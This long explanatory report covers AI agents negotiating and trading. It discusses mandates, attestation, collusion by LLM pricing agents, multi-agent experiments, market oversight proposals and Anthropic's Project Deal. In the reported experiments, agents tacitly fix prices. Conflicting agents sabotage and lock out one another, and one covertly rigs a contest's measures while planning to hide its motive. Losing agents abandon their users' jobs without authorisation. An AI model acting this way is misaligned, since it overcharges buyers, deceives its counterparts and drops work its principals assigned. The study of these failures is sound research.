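That 3 per cent rate of truthful bidding makes Llama 3.1 look worse than it was, since its average bid was within a point of the item's value of 90. But its bids ranged from 75 to 100, and those errors would cost money against rivals who bid closer to 90. If a rival bid 80, an agent that bid 75 would lose an item on which it could have gained 10. An agent that bid 100 against a rival's 95 would win the item but pay 95, which is 5 more than it was worth. A program that sees only the messages can't catch either error because it doesn't know what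 the item is worth to the bidder, but a check run by the owner could.

In a third test, three agents had to divide five tasks and reached agreement in one of 24 attempts. The researchers attribute this partly to a flaw in their set-up. They used two small models from one family, so the experiment shows little about how stronger models would behave, and they did not measure how much delay the checks add. Even so, the two models behaved differently in the auction, which is another reason to retest an agent after a change of model.

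### Proof of the rule and proof of the value

The factory may also want evidence about the seller's agent. Attestation is technical evidence that the other side can verify, showing that an agent has a stated identity, mandate or rule. For example, a seller could promise to use a pricing rule that always leaves the buyer a fair share, and prove that its software followed it.

Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, shows mathematically that trade can still fail. In Xie's model, neither side knows exactly what the product is worth to the buyer. The seller's agent estimates this value as m_S and promises to leave the buyer a share η of it. The buyer's agent has its own estimate, m_B, and demands a share σ. They can trade only if

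(1 − η) × m_S ≤ (1 − σ) × m_B

The left side is the seller's price and the right side is the most the buyer's agent will pay. Suppose both companies adopt the same rule, that the buyer should keep 12.5 per cent of the value. The factory's agent values fast delivery at $1,200, so it accepts prices up to $1,050. The seller's agent uses data from other customers to estimate the value at $1,280, so it asks for $1,120, which the factory's agent rejects. If $1,200 is correct, a sale at $1,120 would have gained the factory $80 and the seller $220.

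Even if the seller proved that it applied the 12.5 per cent rule, the deal would still fail because the factory's agent disputes the $1,280 value. If the seller could show that similar factories lost more from idle production lines than this factory had assumed, the agent might raise its own estimate to $1,280 and accept the price.

Such evidence is risky for the buyer, since a seller has an incentive to show only data that justify a higher price. Xie therefore distinguishes the two kinds of proof. Proof that the seller followed a restrained rule protects the buyer from unauthorised overcharging, but proof of the seller's information may help the seller charge more. Neither proves what the machine is worth, so a factory that is certain of its $1,200 limit should keep it, whatever data the seller shows.

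In the same model, the seller can also profit from restraint because the two sides expect to trade again. An offer above the buyer's limit harms the relationship even if the buyer rejects it, which reduces the seller's later profits. This incentive works only if the buyer can connect the offer to the seller, so it is much weaker for a seller that can return under a new identity.

### Identity and reversal

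*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to make agents traceable. One is to tie an agent's actions to a person or company that can be held responsible for them. Another is to give each agent an identifier that carries verified information about it, such as certificates from outside testers. The factory could then refuse to deal with an agent if no person or company is responsible for it, and could recognize that an agent making an offer in June had made a misleading one in March.

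They also proposed rollbacks, which would let someone void or undo an agent's actions, much as a bank can reverse a fraudulent card payment. Rollbacks are most useful when someone notices the fault quickly. If the factory's agent buys two machines by mistake, cancelling one within an hour costs the seller almost nothing. After three days, the seller may have paid for overtime and booked a special truck.

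A general right to cancel would also invite abuse. The factory could secure a machine at $1,050, keep looking for a lower price and cancel when it found one. Sellers would charge more to cover that risk. A safer rule would allow reversal only for specific faults, such as a missing or expired mandate, and only for a short period. Reversal can't repair every loss. If the agent disclosed the $1,200 limit, the seller still knows it after returning the payment.

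Chan and colleagues described what such systems should do, but much of the engineering remains to be done. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, has committed £50 million to a programme called Scaling Trust. It aims to let agents coordinate, negotiate and verify claims securely even when their owners have no prior reason to trust each other. In the machine sale, the factory's agent could prove that the factory can pay $1,050 without revealing that it would pay $1,200.

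### Procurement agents in use

Some companies have used negotiating agents without these systems, because an agent that bargains with human suppliers needs only its own side's rules. Walmart tested software from Pactum in 2021. Like many large buyers, it had too many suppliers for its staff to negotiate with them all, and many smaller suppliers were on standard terms that had never been discussed. Walmart's buyers set the permitted terms in advance, and a chat program negotiated within them. The program could, for example, offer a supplier longer notice before termination if the supplier gave a discount or accepted later payment.

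Remko Van Hoek, Michael DeWitt and colleagues reported the results in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2022. The pilot involved 89 suppliers to Walmart's Canadian business. The program reached agreements with 64 per cent of them, against a target of 20 per cent, in an average of 11 days. Walmart saved an average of 1.5 per cent on the spending it negotiated and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days.

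On a $1,050 machine, a saving of 1.5 per cent is about $16. That would hardly cover a human negotiator's time, but it adds up over thousands of small contracts. The figures can't show that the program bargains better than a person, since many of these contracts would otherwise not have been negotiated at all, and some of the article's authors worked for Walmart. The trial also came before current language models, so it is better evidence for fixed limits and prepared trade-offs than for free conversation.

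### What a tight mandate costs

Walmart could accept that a third of its negotiations failed, because it already had terms with those suppliers. The factory gets nothing if its negotiation fails. The main objection to strict mandates is that a rule that blocks bad deals will also block some good ones.

The factory's loss depends on what it restricts. Suppose it lowers its limit for fast delivery from $1,200 to $1,100, and sellers' costs are equally likely to fall anywhere from $800 to $1,200. A quarter of the worthwhile sales become impossible, but these have the smallest gains and account for only about 6 per cent of the total surplus. The lower limit also reduces the damage from a leak. A seller who discovers it will ask for $1,099, which leaves the factory a gain of $101 instead of $1.

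Leaving out a term can cost much more. If the manager authorises only four-week delivery, the factory and the seller lose $100 of the possible $300, even if the agents bargain perfectly. A sensible mandate can therefore be fairly strict about price while allowing as many delivery dates and other terms as the manager can value. For the rest, Xie suggests that the agent refuse anything over the budget, accept clearly good offers automatically, ask for evidence where it could settle a specific doubt, and involve a person only when the value at stake exceeds the cost of waiting. In the machine sale a day's wait costs about $9.50, so it is worth asking the manager about a service contract that might be worth $80, but not about one that might be worth $5.

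Xie also replies that better proof would let both sides relax their mandates. In one worked example, a product is worth either 1 or 3 to the buyer, with a 30 per cent chance of 3. Without proof, the seller can still charge high prices, and the buyer protects itself by demanding 25 per cent of the estimated value. The seller sometimes asks a price that only the more optimistic buyers accept, and 24 per cent of possible sales fail. With proof that the seller is following a restrained rule, the buyer demands only 5 per cent and every sale goes ahead. The seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10, before the cost of supplying the proof, and the buyer's average gain rises from about 0.47 to 0.56.

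The example shows that this can happen, but it depends on finely chosen numbers. Xie set the buyer's cost of running the stricter mandate at 0.223. If that cost were below about 0.220, the buyer would keep the strict mandate even with proof, and if it were above about 0.228, the buyer would never have chosen it. No experiment has tested whether companies would relax their mandates in practice. The benefit Xie predicts would appear in the limits that managers write once they have the proof, so counting the offers that a check rejects wouldn't measure it.

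## 2024 to 2026: price-fixing and conflict among many agents

A check before commitment examines one deal at a time, so it can't detect a fault that only appears across many deals. In the earlier example, three competing sellers have costs of $900, $960 and $1,020 for one-week delivery, and competition makes the cheapest seller charge just under $960. If all three hold out for $1,150, the factory's agent can bargain sensibly with each of them and still pay about $190 too much. The check approves the deal because fast delivery is worth $1,200 to the factory. The sellers' agents would also pass a two-party test, since they respect their limits and earn good profits.

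### High prices without an agreement

The sellers don't have to talk to each other for this to happen. Suppose two sellers each have a cost of $900 and compete for ten orders a month. Buyers choose the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Both sellers now charge $1,100, and one considers a cut to $1,090:

| What happens | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Seller's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
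| It keeps its price at $1,100 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| It cuts, and the rival does not react | $1,900 | $1,900 | $1,900 | $5,700 |
| It cuts, and both charge $910 for the next two months | $1,900 | $50 | $50 | $2,000 |

Cutting the price is profitable only if the rival ignores the cut. A seller that expects two months of low prices as punishment, followed by a return to $1,100, earns more by leaving its price alone. The return to high prices rewards the seller for not cutting again. For this to work, each seller only needs to see the other's prices.

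*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can learn to collude by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of how much profit each price will bring in each situation. In a simulated market, they consistently learned to charge more than competing firms would. A price cut set off a limited period of punishment, and then prices gradually rose again. The result held when the researchers changed the number of firms or gave them different costs.

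Some economists doubted that this would happen in practice, because the programs needed long and costly training and a competitor could easily exploit them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, therefore tried language models, which need no extra training to set prices. Two agents running on GPT-4 each set the price for one firm over 300 rounds. They saw both firms' recent prices and their own sales and profits, and could write notes to themselves for the next round. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that they cooperate and no mention that the competitor was also a program.

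With the demand formula in this experiment and a cost of 1 per unit, competing firms would charge about 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92. Fish and colleagues ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. One version told the agent not to take actions that would undermine profitability, and the other reminded it that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the profitability version led to much higher prices, sometimes above the single owner's price, and to total profits close to the maximum. A manager could write either version without thinking about fixing prices, so a regulator would learn little by looking for suspicious instructions.

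The agents behaved much like the sellers in the table. After a rival cut its price, they tended to charge less for several rounds, by shrinking amounts. To test whether concern about price wars affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and continued from there. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that such concerns raise prices when they appear in the notes, but only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so they are probably only part of the explanation.

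Fish and colleagues have since obtained similar results with GPT-5.2 and with firms that used different pricing agents, so better models evidently don't remove the problem. But the simulated buyers responded to prices according to a fixed formula, whereas a real factory that received three suspiciously similar offers could invite a fourth supplier to bid.

Agents can also avoid competing by selling different things. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents chose how much of several products to sell, and they divided the market among themselves. Two machine sellers could do the same if one took the rush orders and the other took the slow ones. Each factory would then receive only one serious offer, and a test that compared the two sellers' prices would find nothing unusual.

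Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar pricing game with more sellers. Between three and eight Claude agents sold the same product, which cost each of them 10, and each had to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

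The agreed minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers competing hard to sell identical goods should also end up charging the same price, close to their cost. The gap between price and cost would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic did not report it.

The obvious precaution for the factory is to collect bids privately, because a seller's agent that can't see its rivals' offers will find it harder to notice and punish a price cut. Sellers could still collude, since one that suddenly loses an order can guess why, and a private channel between their agents would defeat the precaution altogether.

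### Copies that make the same choice

The pricing agents also had reason to move together because they were copies of one model. Anthropic found that such copies often make the same choice even when they have thousands of options. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a program the same name. In another, agents with no guidance on subject repeatedly called their first short story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group of agents had to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program.

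This causes problems when the agents share a scarce resource. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. Many wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed one another at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score.

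The factory's trade could suffer in the same way. If forty factories use the same model to buy machines, all forty agents may choose Monday morning to ask for fast delivery. Each request is sensible by itself, but the workshop can finish only six machines a week. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its test agents did, because they will come from different companies and have different instructions. It suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules for using a resource, though the pricing game shows that they might also agree on prices there.

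A forum helped when the work was easy to divide. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws, discuss their work and review one another's findings. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Agents working alone on assigned parts of the code found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but it could search anywhere in the code. Within the parts assigned to the separate agents, the two methods were about equally efficient. The methods had only 12 flaws in common, so using both would find more than using either alone. A group running on Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

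Coordination was much harder when the agents depended on one another's work. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to write an online fantasy game. It tried letting them form their own teams, assigning roles and appointing one agent as chief executive, but this made little difference, and all the games were bad. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but they completed few of them because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their changes, mainly by avoiding one another's files. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still completed most of its changes.

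In one of two other experiments, both on trust, an agent had to choose routes or make similar decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could detect the liar by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent.

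In the other, four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and each also knew something that favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. In a team of AI purchasing agents, the one that knows a supplier often delivers late might therefore not mention it, or the others might ignore it. Making the agents more suspicious would help against the lying scout but could make this second failure worse.

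### Incompatible jobs on one machine

In one experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model conflicting instructions. Each had to rewrite a program on a shared computer, but in a different programming language from the others. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, with each run lasting up to four hours.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's software, locked one another out of the computer and disguised their own programs to protect them. The models differed mainly in how the conflict ended:

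- Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs.
- With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended when one agent forced the others out, or had not ended when time ran out.
- Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, by one means or another.

In some runs, all but one of the agents gave up. In better runs, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and meant no harm. They removed their hostile programs, left written apologies and asked for a human to decide. But Mythos models sometimes locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, so a model can have a high truce rate and still commit a lot of sabotage.

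In several runs, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce by agreeing to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program ran best. The agent using the programming language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and noted privately that it should avoid appearing to choose them for that reason. The losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions, which ended the conflict, but none of the users had authorised their agent to give up the job because it lost a contest.

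The experiment used only groups of identical Claude models, so it can't show how agents from different companies would treat one another. The damage also depended on how much control each agent had over the shared computer. An operator could have prevented the lockouts by not giving the agents that control, much as a factory keeps the signing key away from its negotiating model.

Milder conflicts also leave people worse off. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of users who shared resources such as a computing budget or the money for a food order. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four settings. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, and some groups stalled as they grew.

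The remedies depended on the setting. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget. For food orders, blocking an agent from ordering until it had read its messages helped. That block is easy to copy in purchasing, where two departments' agents might otherwise both order the same machine.

### Who answers first

A market can also go wrong when its agents neither collude nor fight. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated markets for Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. The customer got no value from a purchase unless it included every item and feature they wanted. If a meal with outdoor seating was worth $24 to a customer, paying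 $10 for it left them $14 better off, while paying $10 for the same meal indoors left them $10 worse off.

When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved close to the highest possible total gain for customers. They did less well with an ordinary search tool. Lengthening the list from three results to a hundred in the larger restaurant market also reduced customers' total gain, by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

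The order in which offers arrived affected the models' choices far more than the order of the search results. Leading models chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, whatever each one's position in the list. But all the models favoured the business that made the first offer, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and hardly ever chose the third. The most balanced result came from GPT-4.1 when choosing contractors. It chose the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent.

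Suppose one seller offers the factory a machine for $1,150 within a second, and another offers it for $1,000 ten minutes later, on otherwise identical terms. An agent that accepts the first offer loses its principal $150, even though it stayed within its limit. If most buyers' agents did this, sellers would gain more from replying quickly than from lowering their prices. This harm would be hard to see in a test with one buyer and one seller, because no other seller could make a better offer later.

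Bansal and colleagues tested models that are now old, and newer ones may wait longer before accepting an offer. A developer can also prevent most of the harm with a rule in code. The Contract Net of 1980 already let a manager set a deadline for bids. The factory's checking program could block signing until the deadline passes, then rank all the offers by value.

### Testing a market instead of an agent

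A group test needs a competitive benchmark, since a price can be too high while every agent obeys its instructions. For a simulated market, the tester knows the sellers' costs and can place the average price on a scale:

(average price − competitive price) / (single owner's price − competitive price)

A score of 0 means full competition, and 1 means that the sellers charge as much as a single owner of all of them would. For the three machine sellers, the competitive price is about $960, and a single owner could charge nearly $1,200. A price of $1,150 is about $190 above the competitive price, out of a possible $240, so it scores about 0.8.

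The tester should then look for the cause, for example by forcing one seller's agent to cut its price for a single round. If its rivals respond by keeping their own prices low for several rounds and then raise them again, the threat of such punishment is probably keeping prices high. The tester should repeat this with differently worded instructions, since wording changed prices so much in the experiments by Fish and colleagues.

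Studies should report results separately for each model, for fast and slow repliers, and for large and small firms, because prices and average gains don't show who benefits. If ten factories gain an average of $100, each may have gained $100, or five may have gained $190 and five only $10. Paliskara and colleagues' comparison with a single shared agent is also useful because it shows how much the group loses when its agents fail to coordinate. They have released three of their four settings as a public benchmark, MAMUBench.

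To test how agents handle disputes, the tester can give two of them incompatible instructions. The tester should record how long they take to settle, whether they undo any damage, whether they ask a human, and whether each agent still follows its principal's instructions. Counting only truces would miss the agents that dropped their users' jobs after losing a contest.

Such tests need many separate markets. Ten thousand sales in one simulated market may all reflect a single pattern of high prices, so for this purpose they count as one result. If a tester runs 20 independent markets and finds no collusion in any of them, the same calculation as for broken price limits shows that the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

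### Rules for a whole market

Outside a simulation, nobody knows all the sellers' costs, and no single company controls all the agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose rules for the market itself in *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper written mostly at Google DeepMind. They call trade between agents a "sandbox economy" and are most concerned with its permeability, meaning how easily trouble there can spread to the ordinary economy. They expect a highly permeable one to emerge by accident. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices.

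One barrier would be a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a completely sealed market would be useless. They point out that no single firm can decide how permeable the market is. A seller that accepted only the special currency would lose customers to one that took dollars.

One proposal would give each user the same budget of credits to bid for shared resources, to stop people with better agents from taking everything. Suppose two factories each have 100 credits and want the same emergency repair slot. The slot is worth 60 credits to the first and 40 to the second, and the first gets it for 50. The first now has the slot and 50 credits, worth 110 to it in total, so it would not swap them for the second's 100 credits. The second would not swap either, since the slot and 50 credits are worth only 90 to it. Neither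 factory prefers what the other has, so the result passes what the philosopher Ronald Dworkin called the "envy test".

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may still bid better than others with the same budget. The auction also leaves out anyone who has no agent. It suits shared resources, such as computing time, much better than the machine sale, where the seller wants money.

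The proposed oversight plan has three levels. Automated monitors would watch trades as they happen and enforce simple rules, other programs would freeze suspicious transactions and collect evidence, and human experts would decide only the hardest cases. All three levels would rely on records that nobody can alter. Agents would also carry signed credentials that a regulator could revoke, such as a marketplace's statement that a seller has completed its past sales.

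This could work well against fraud or a runaway program. It is less suited to quiet price coordination, because if three sellers all charged $1,150, the monitor would have to distinguish collusion from a shared rise in the price of steel. Freezing every such sale would also delay honest trades. And if the monitors ran on the same model as the traders, they might make the same mistakes.

Tomašev and colleagues also want the law to treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, as it treats a corporation. They draw on the philosopher Christian List, whom Franklin and Rachman (2026) interviewed in *Q&A* about agent swarms. List's examples of group agents include firms and nation-states. The comparison fits a team of agents that share a goal and divide up the work. It is much less convincing for three rival sellers that only react to one another's prices, and it would not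 settle which of them should pay. Tomašev and colleagues recommend small supervised trials before wider use, which is sensible given how little of the plan anyone has tested.

Davenport (2026) makes a simpler proposal in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, arguing that people can follow perhaps fewer than ten agents at once and that large swarms should be illegal. A limit might reduce the harm from one owner's runaway swarm, but it would not stop price coordination, which needed only two agents in the experiments by Fish and colleagues.

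Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, focuses more on who has the authority to act. Nobody authorises the going prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of bargains, even though a principal authorises each bargain. Baronchelli and colleagues had groups of language-model agents play a game in which two agents earn a reward for choosing the same name. A group could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent showed that preference alone, so testing each agent separately would have missed it.

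Baronchelli adds that people may not know when their agent has served them badly. In Anthropic's Project Deal, for example, people with a weaker model got worse prices without noticing. People who don't notice can't be expected to complain, which is an argument for giving someone else the power to investigate.

Baronchelli disagrees with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes that a single ruler is the cure for disorder, and expects that a few large platforms will instead each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Baronchelli thinks it would be better to give different institutions different powers, as existing markets suggest. The test is whether someone harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach an institution with the authority to correct it.

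When AI agents trade with each other, a marketplace could set the bidding rules, a competition authority could demand the sellers' records, and a court could cancel a contract. Payment companies could block traders that broke the rules. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) argues for giving payment companies this power because a small number of banks and card networks handle most payments and already have to block illegal ones. Dividing these powers would make it harder for a platform that profits from high prices to be the only judge of them.

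With divided authority, each institution would see only part of the problem. The marketplace knows the offers but not the sellers' costs, and a payment company knows what the factory paid but not which cheaper offers never reached it. The competition authority could find out the costs, but an investigation might take months, whereas in the flash crash American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The institutions would therefore need an agreed rule about who may halt trading at once, for how long, and who compensates the factory if the alarm is false.

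## December 2025 to September 2026: markets in which agents traded for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded people's real belongings on their behalf for one week in December 2025. The 69 participants were all employees at the company's San Francisco office.

Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, the prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Their answers went into the agent's instructions. Everyone started with $100. Anthropic paid this afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what each person's agent had bought and sold.

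The agents traded in a Slack channel. Software called on them in random order, and each agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal on its turn. They bargained in ordinary language with no set protocol, and nobody could intervene. An agent couldn't check a price with its principal or ask for approval. Anthropic does not recommend this arrangement outside an experiment.

In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then met and handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. One participant had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. Looking to buy a bicycle, this agent posted an advertisement and mentioned that it had up to $100 to spend. Another agent suggested about $75 for an old folding bike, the cowboy agent pointed to the bike's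 faults and offered $55, and they settled on $65. Sellers could already know the buyer had $100, because every participant did, but the advertisement also revealed that this buyer would consider spending all of it on a bike.

### Four copies of one market

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets decided what people took home. Participants could watch two of the markets on Slack, but they did not know how the markets differed or which one would count.

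The random draw matters because people who choose different agents also differ in other ways. If the owners of the best goods had picked the strongest model, Opus would have earned higher prices even if it bargained no better than Haiku. Running the market more than once also helped, because different agents could sell the same item. In one run, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several buyers competed for it. In another, a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35.

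Anthropic estimated these effects of having Opus instead of Haiku:

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling an item | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the effects on price and the number of deals are unlikely to be due to chance, while the effects on satisfaction and the likelihood of a sale could be.

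The two price estimates compare the same item's prices in different markets, using 161 items that sold in at least two of the four. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so a person represented by Haiku gave up about an eighth of the mean price on each deal. Given the p-values, the true effects could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 cents to $5.

An eighth is much more than the 2 per cent that weaker agents overpaid in the simulated retail negotiations that Stanford HAI described. Some of the gap is probably because the goods here were second-hand. Both agents can look up the list price of a new phone, but it is harder to know what a used ruby should cost, so a skilled agent has more room to move the price.

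For the same item, the buyer's model changed the price by $2.45. Opus agents sold to Haiku agents at an average price of $24.18 and to other Opus agents at $18.63, but this $5.55 gap overstates the effect because the two averages cover different goods.

Prices also exist only for deals that closed, and those deals were not a random sample. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, some of the $2.68 comes from its choice of buyers. Anthropic warns that this could overstate the effect of the model. This matters much less to the seller than to a researcher who wants to know why Opus earned more.

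The estimates imply that switching the seller's agent from Haiku to Opus raises the price by $2.68, and switching the buyer's agent lowers it by $2.45. If both sides switch, the price rises by only 23 cents, so a better agent mostly moved money from one colleague to another.

The totals don't show that the extra deals benefited everyone. Of the 782 deals across the four markets, 186 were made in the real one, where everyone had Opus. The other three averaged slightly more, about 199. The comparison is rough because one of those three was also all-Opus, but it suggests that Opus users made their two extra deals partly by getting to the goods before Haiku users did.

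### Telling an agent to bargain hard

Some participants asked for a friendly agent because they were dealing with colleagues. Others wanted an aggressive one, and one told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had asked for an aggressive agent.

Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the difference shrank to about $1, which could be due to chance. Aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell an item, and aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, but both differences could also be due to chance.

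This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the margin of error on the 56 cents is about $4 in either direction. Aggression could have saved buyers as much as Opus did without showing up in the results. People also chose their own instructions, so an aggressive seller may have differed from a friendly one in other ways. Anthropic notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's characteristics and prompts do affect how well their agents perform. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, warm and dominant instructions were also associated with different results, but those entrants had practised and were trying to win, which is more effort than most people would put into selling a plush toy.

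### What the participants noticed

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7. The two ends of the scale meant that the deal was unfair to one side or the other, and 4 meant that it was balanced. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Anthropic also showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result.

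The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* adds in its headline that "the losers don't even notice". The evidence for that is thinner than the evidence on prices. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the Opus result for the preference to be statistically significant by the usual test. Even if 70 per cent of all such people preferred it, a survey this small would detect that only about half the time. The satisfaction scores are also inconclusive, since they are compatible with Opus adding as much as 0.7 of a point. Some of the 11 who preferred the Haiku result may also have had good reasons. Someone who got a wanted book from the Haiku agent could sensibly rank that result first and not care about a few dollars.

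Still, any difference people felt was small, even though they could compare four versions of the same week. An ordinary user sees only one agent's result, and a broken bike sold for $38 looks fine to an owner who doesn't know that another agent got $65 from the same buyer.

The losses are also easy to overlook. The average person in the real market took part in 5.4 deals, so losing about $2.50 on each would add up to roughly $14.

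Deals that an agent fails to make are even harder to notice. Anthropic reported that when Claude ran an office shop in 2025, a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claude did not take up the offer. People noticed the missed opportunity because they were studying the shop's messages. A Haiku user in the 2025 market would have had to read the whole Slack channel to find the two deals that Opus might have made.

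### Project Swap

One Project Deal agent judged its principal's taste correctly but didn't know what he already owned, so it bought him a snowboard identical to his own. This mistake can't be detected from the price the agent paid.

Anthropic measured this kind of failure directly in its second market, Project Swap, which it reported in September 2026. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and traded books on an open trading floor, so that everyone could take home a book they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic compare that person's preferences with the agent's own ranking.

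Ten books make 45 pairs. The agents put 61 per cent of pairs in the same order as their principals, or about 27 of the 45, where guessing would get 22 or 23. Suppose an agent knows the right order for a share k of the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest. Then

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.61

which gives k = 0.22. The agents did as well as if they had known the answer for a little over a fifth of the pairs and guessed the others. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which is fair, but it leaves an agent ignorant of most of what its principal would choose.

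The percentage doesn't measure how much enjoyment people lost. Swapping two books that a reader likes equally well counts as one error, and so does ranking a book the reader would hate above their favourite.

### Poor knowledge and poor trading

The agents did well once trading began. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because of what the agents didn't know about their principals, and much less because of how they traded. The machine sale shows why these two kinds of loss need different remedies. In the second row below, the factory's agent has the wrong figure for what fast delivery is worth, while in the third it has the right figure but bargains badly.

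| Fast delivery is worth, according to the agent | Deal | Factory's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | One week, $1,050 | $150 | $300 |
| $60 | Four weeks, $900 | $100 | $200 |
| $200 | One week, $1,150 | $50 | $300 |

An agent that values speed at only $60 will not pay the seller's extra $100 for fast delivery. It settles for slow delivery at a fair price. Better bargaining would not improve the result, because the agent has the wrong goal. Together, the two sides lose $100. The agent in the third row costs the factory even more, but the seller gains what the factory loses.

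A tester can separate the loss due to poor knowledge of the principals' preferences from the loss due to poor trading by calculating two benchmarks. The first is the best possible result under the principals' true preferences. The second is the result the agents would reach if they traded perfectly on their mistaken beliefs. The difference between the two is the loss from poor knowledge, and any further loss comes from poor trading.

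This also reconciles the two experiments. In Project Deal, a better model earned its user more, mostly at someone else's expense. Such transfers cancel out in the total gains of a whole market, but losses caused by agents knowing too little about their principals remain. A company choosing an agent for itself may therefore care most about the model, while the marketplace's operator has more to gain from better interviews.

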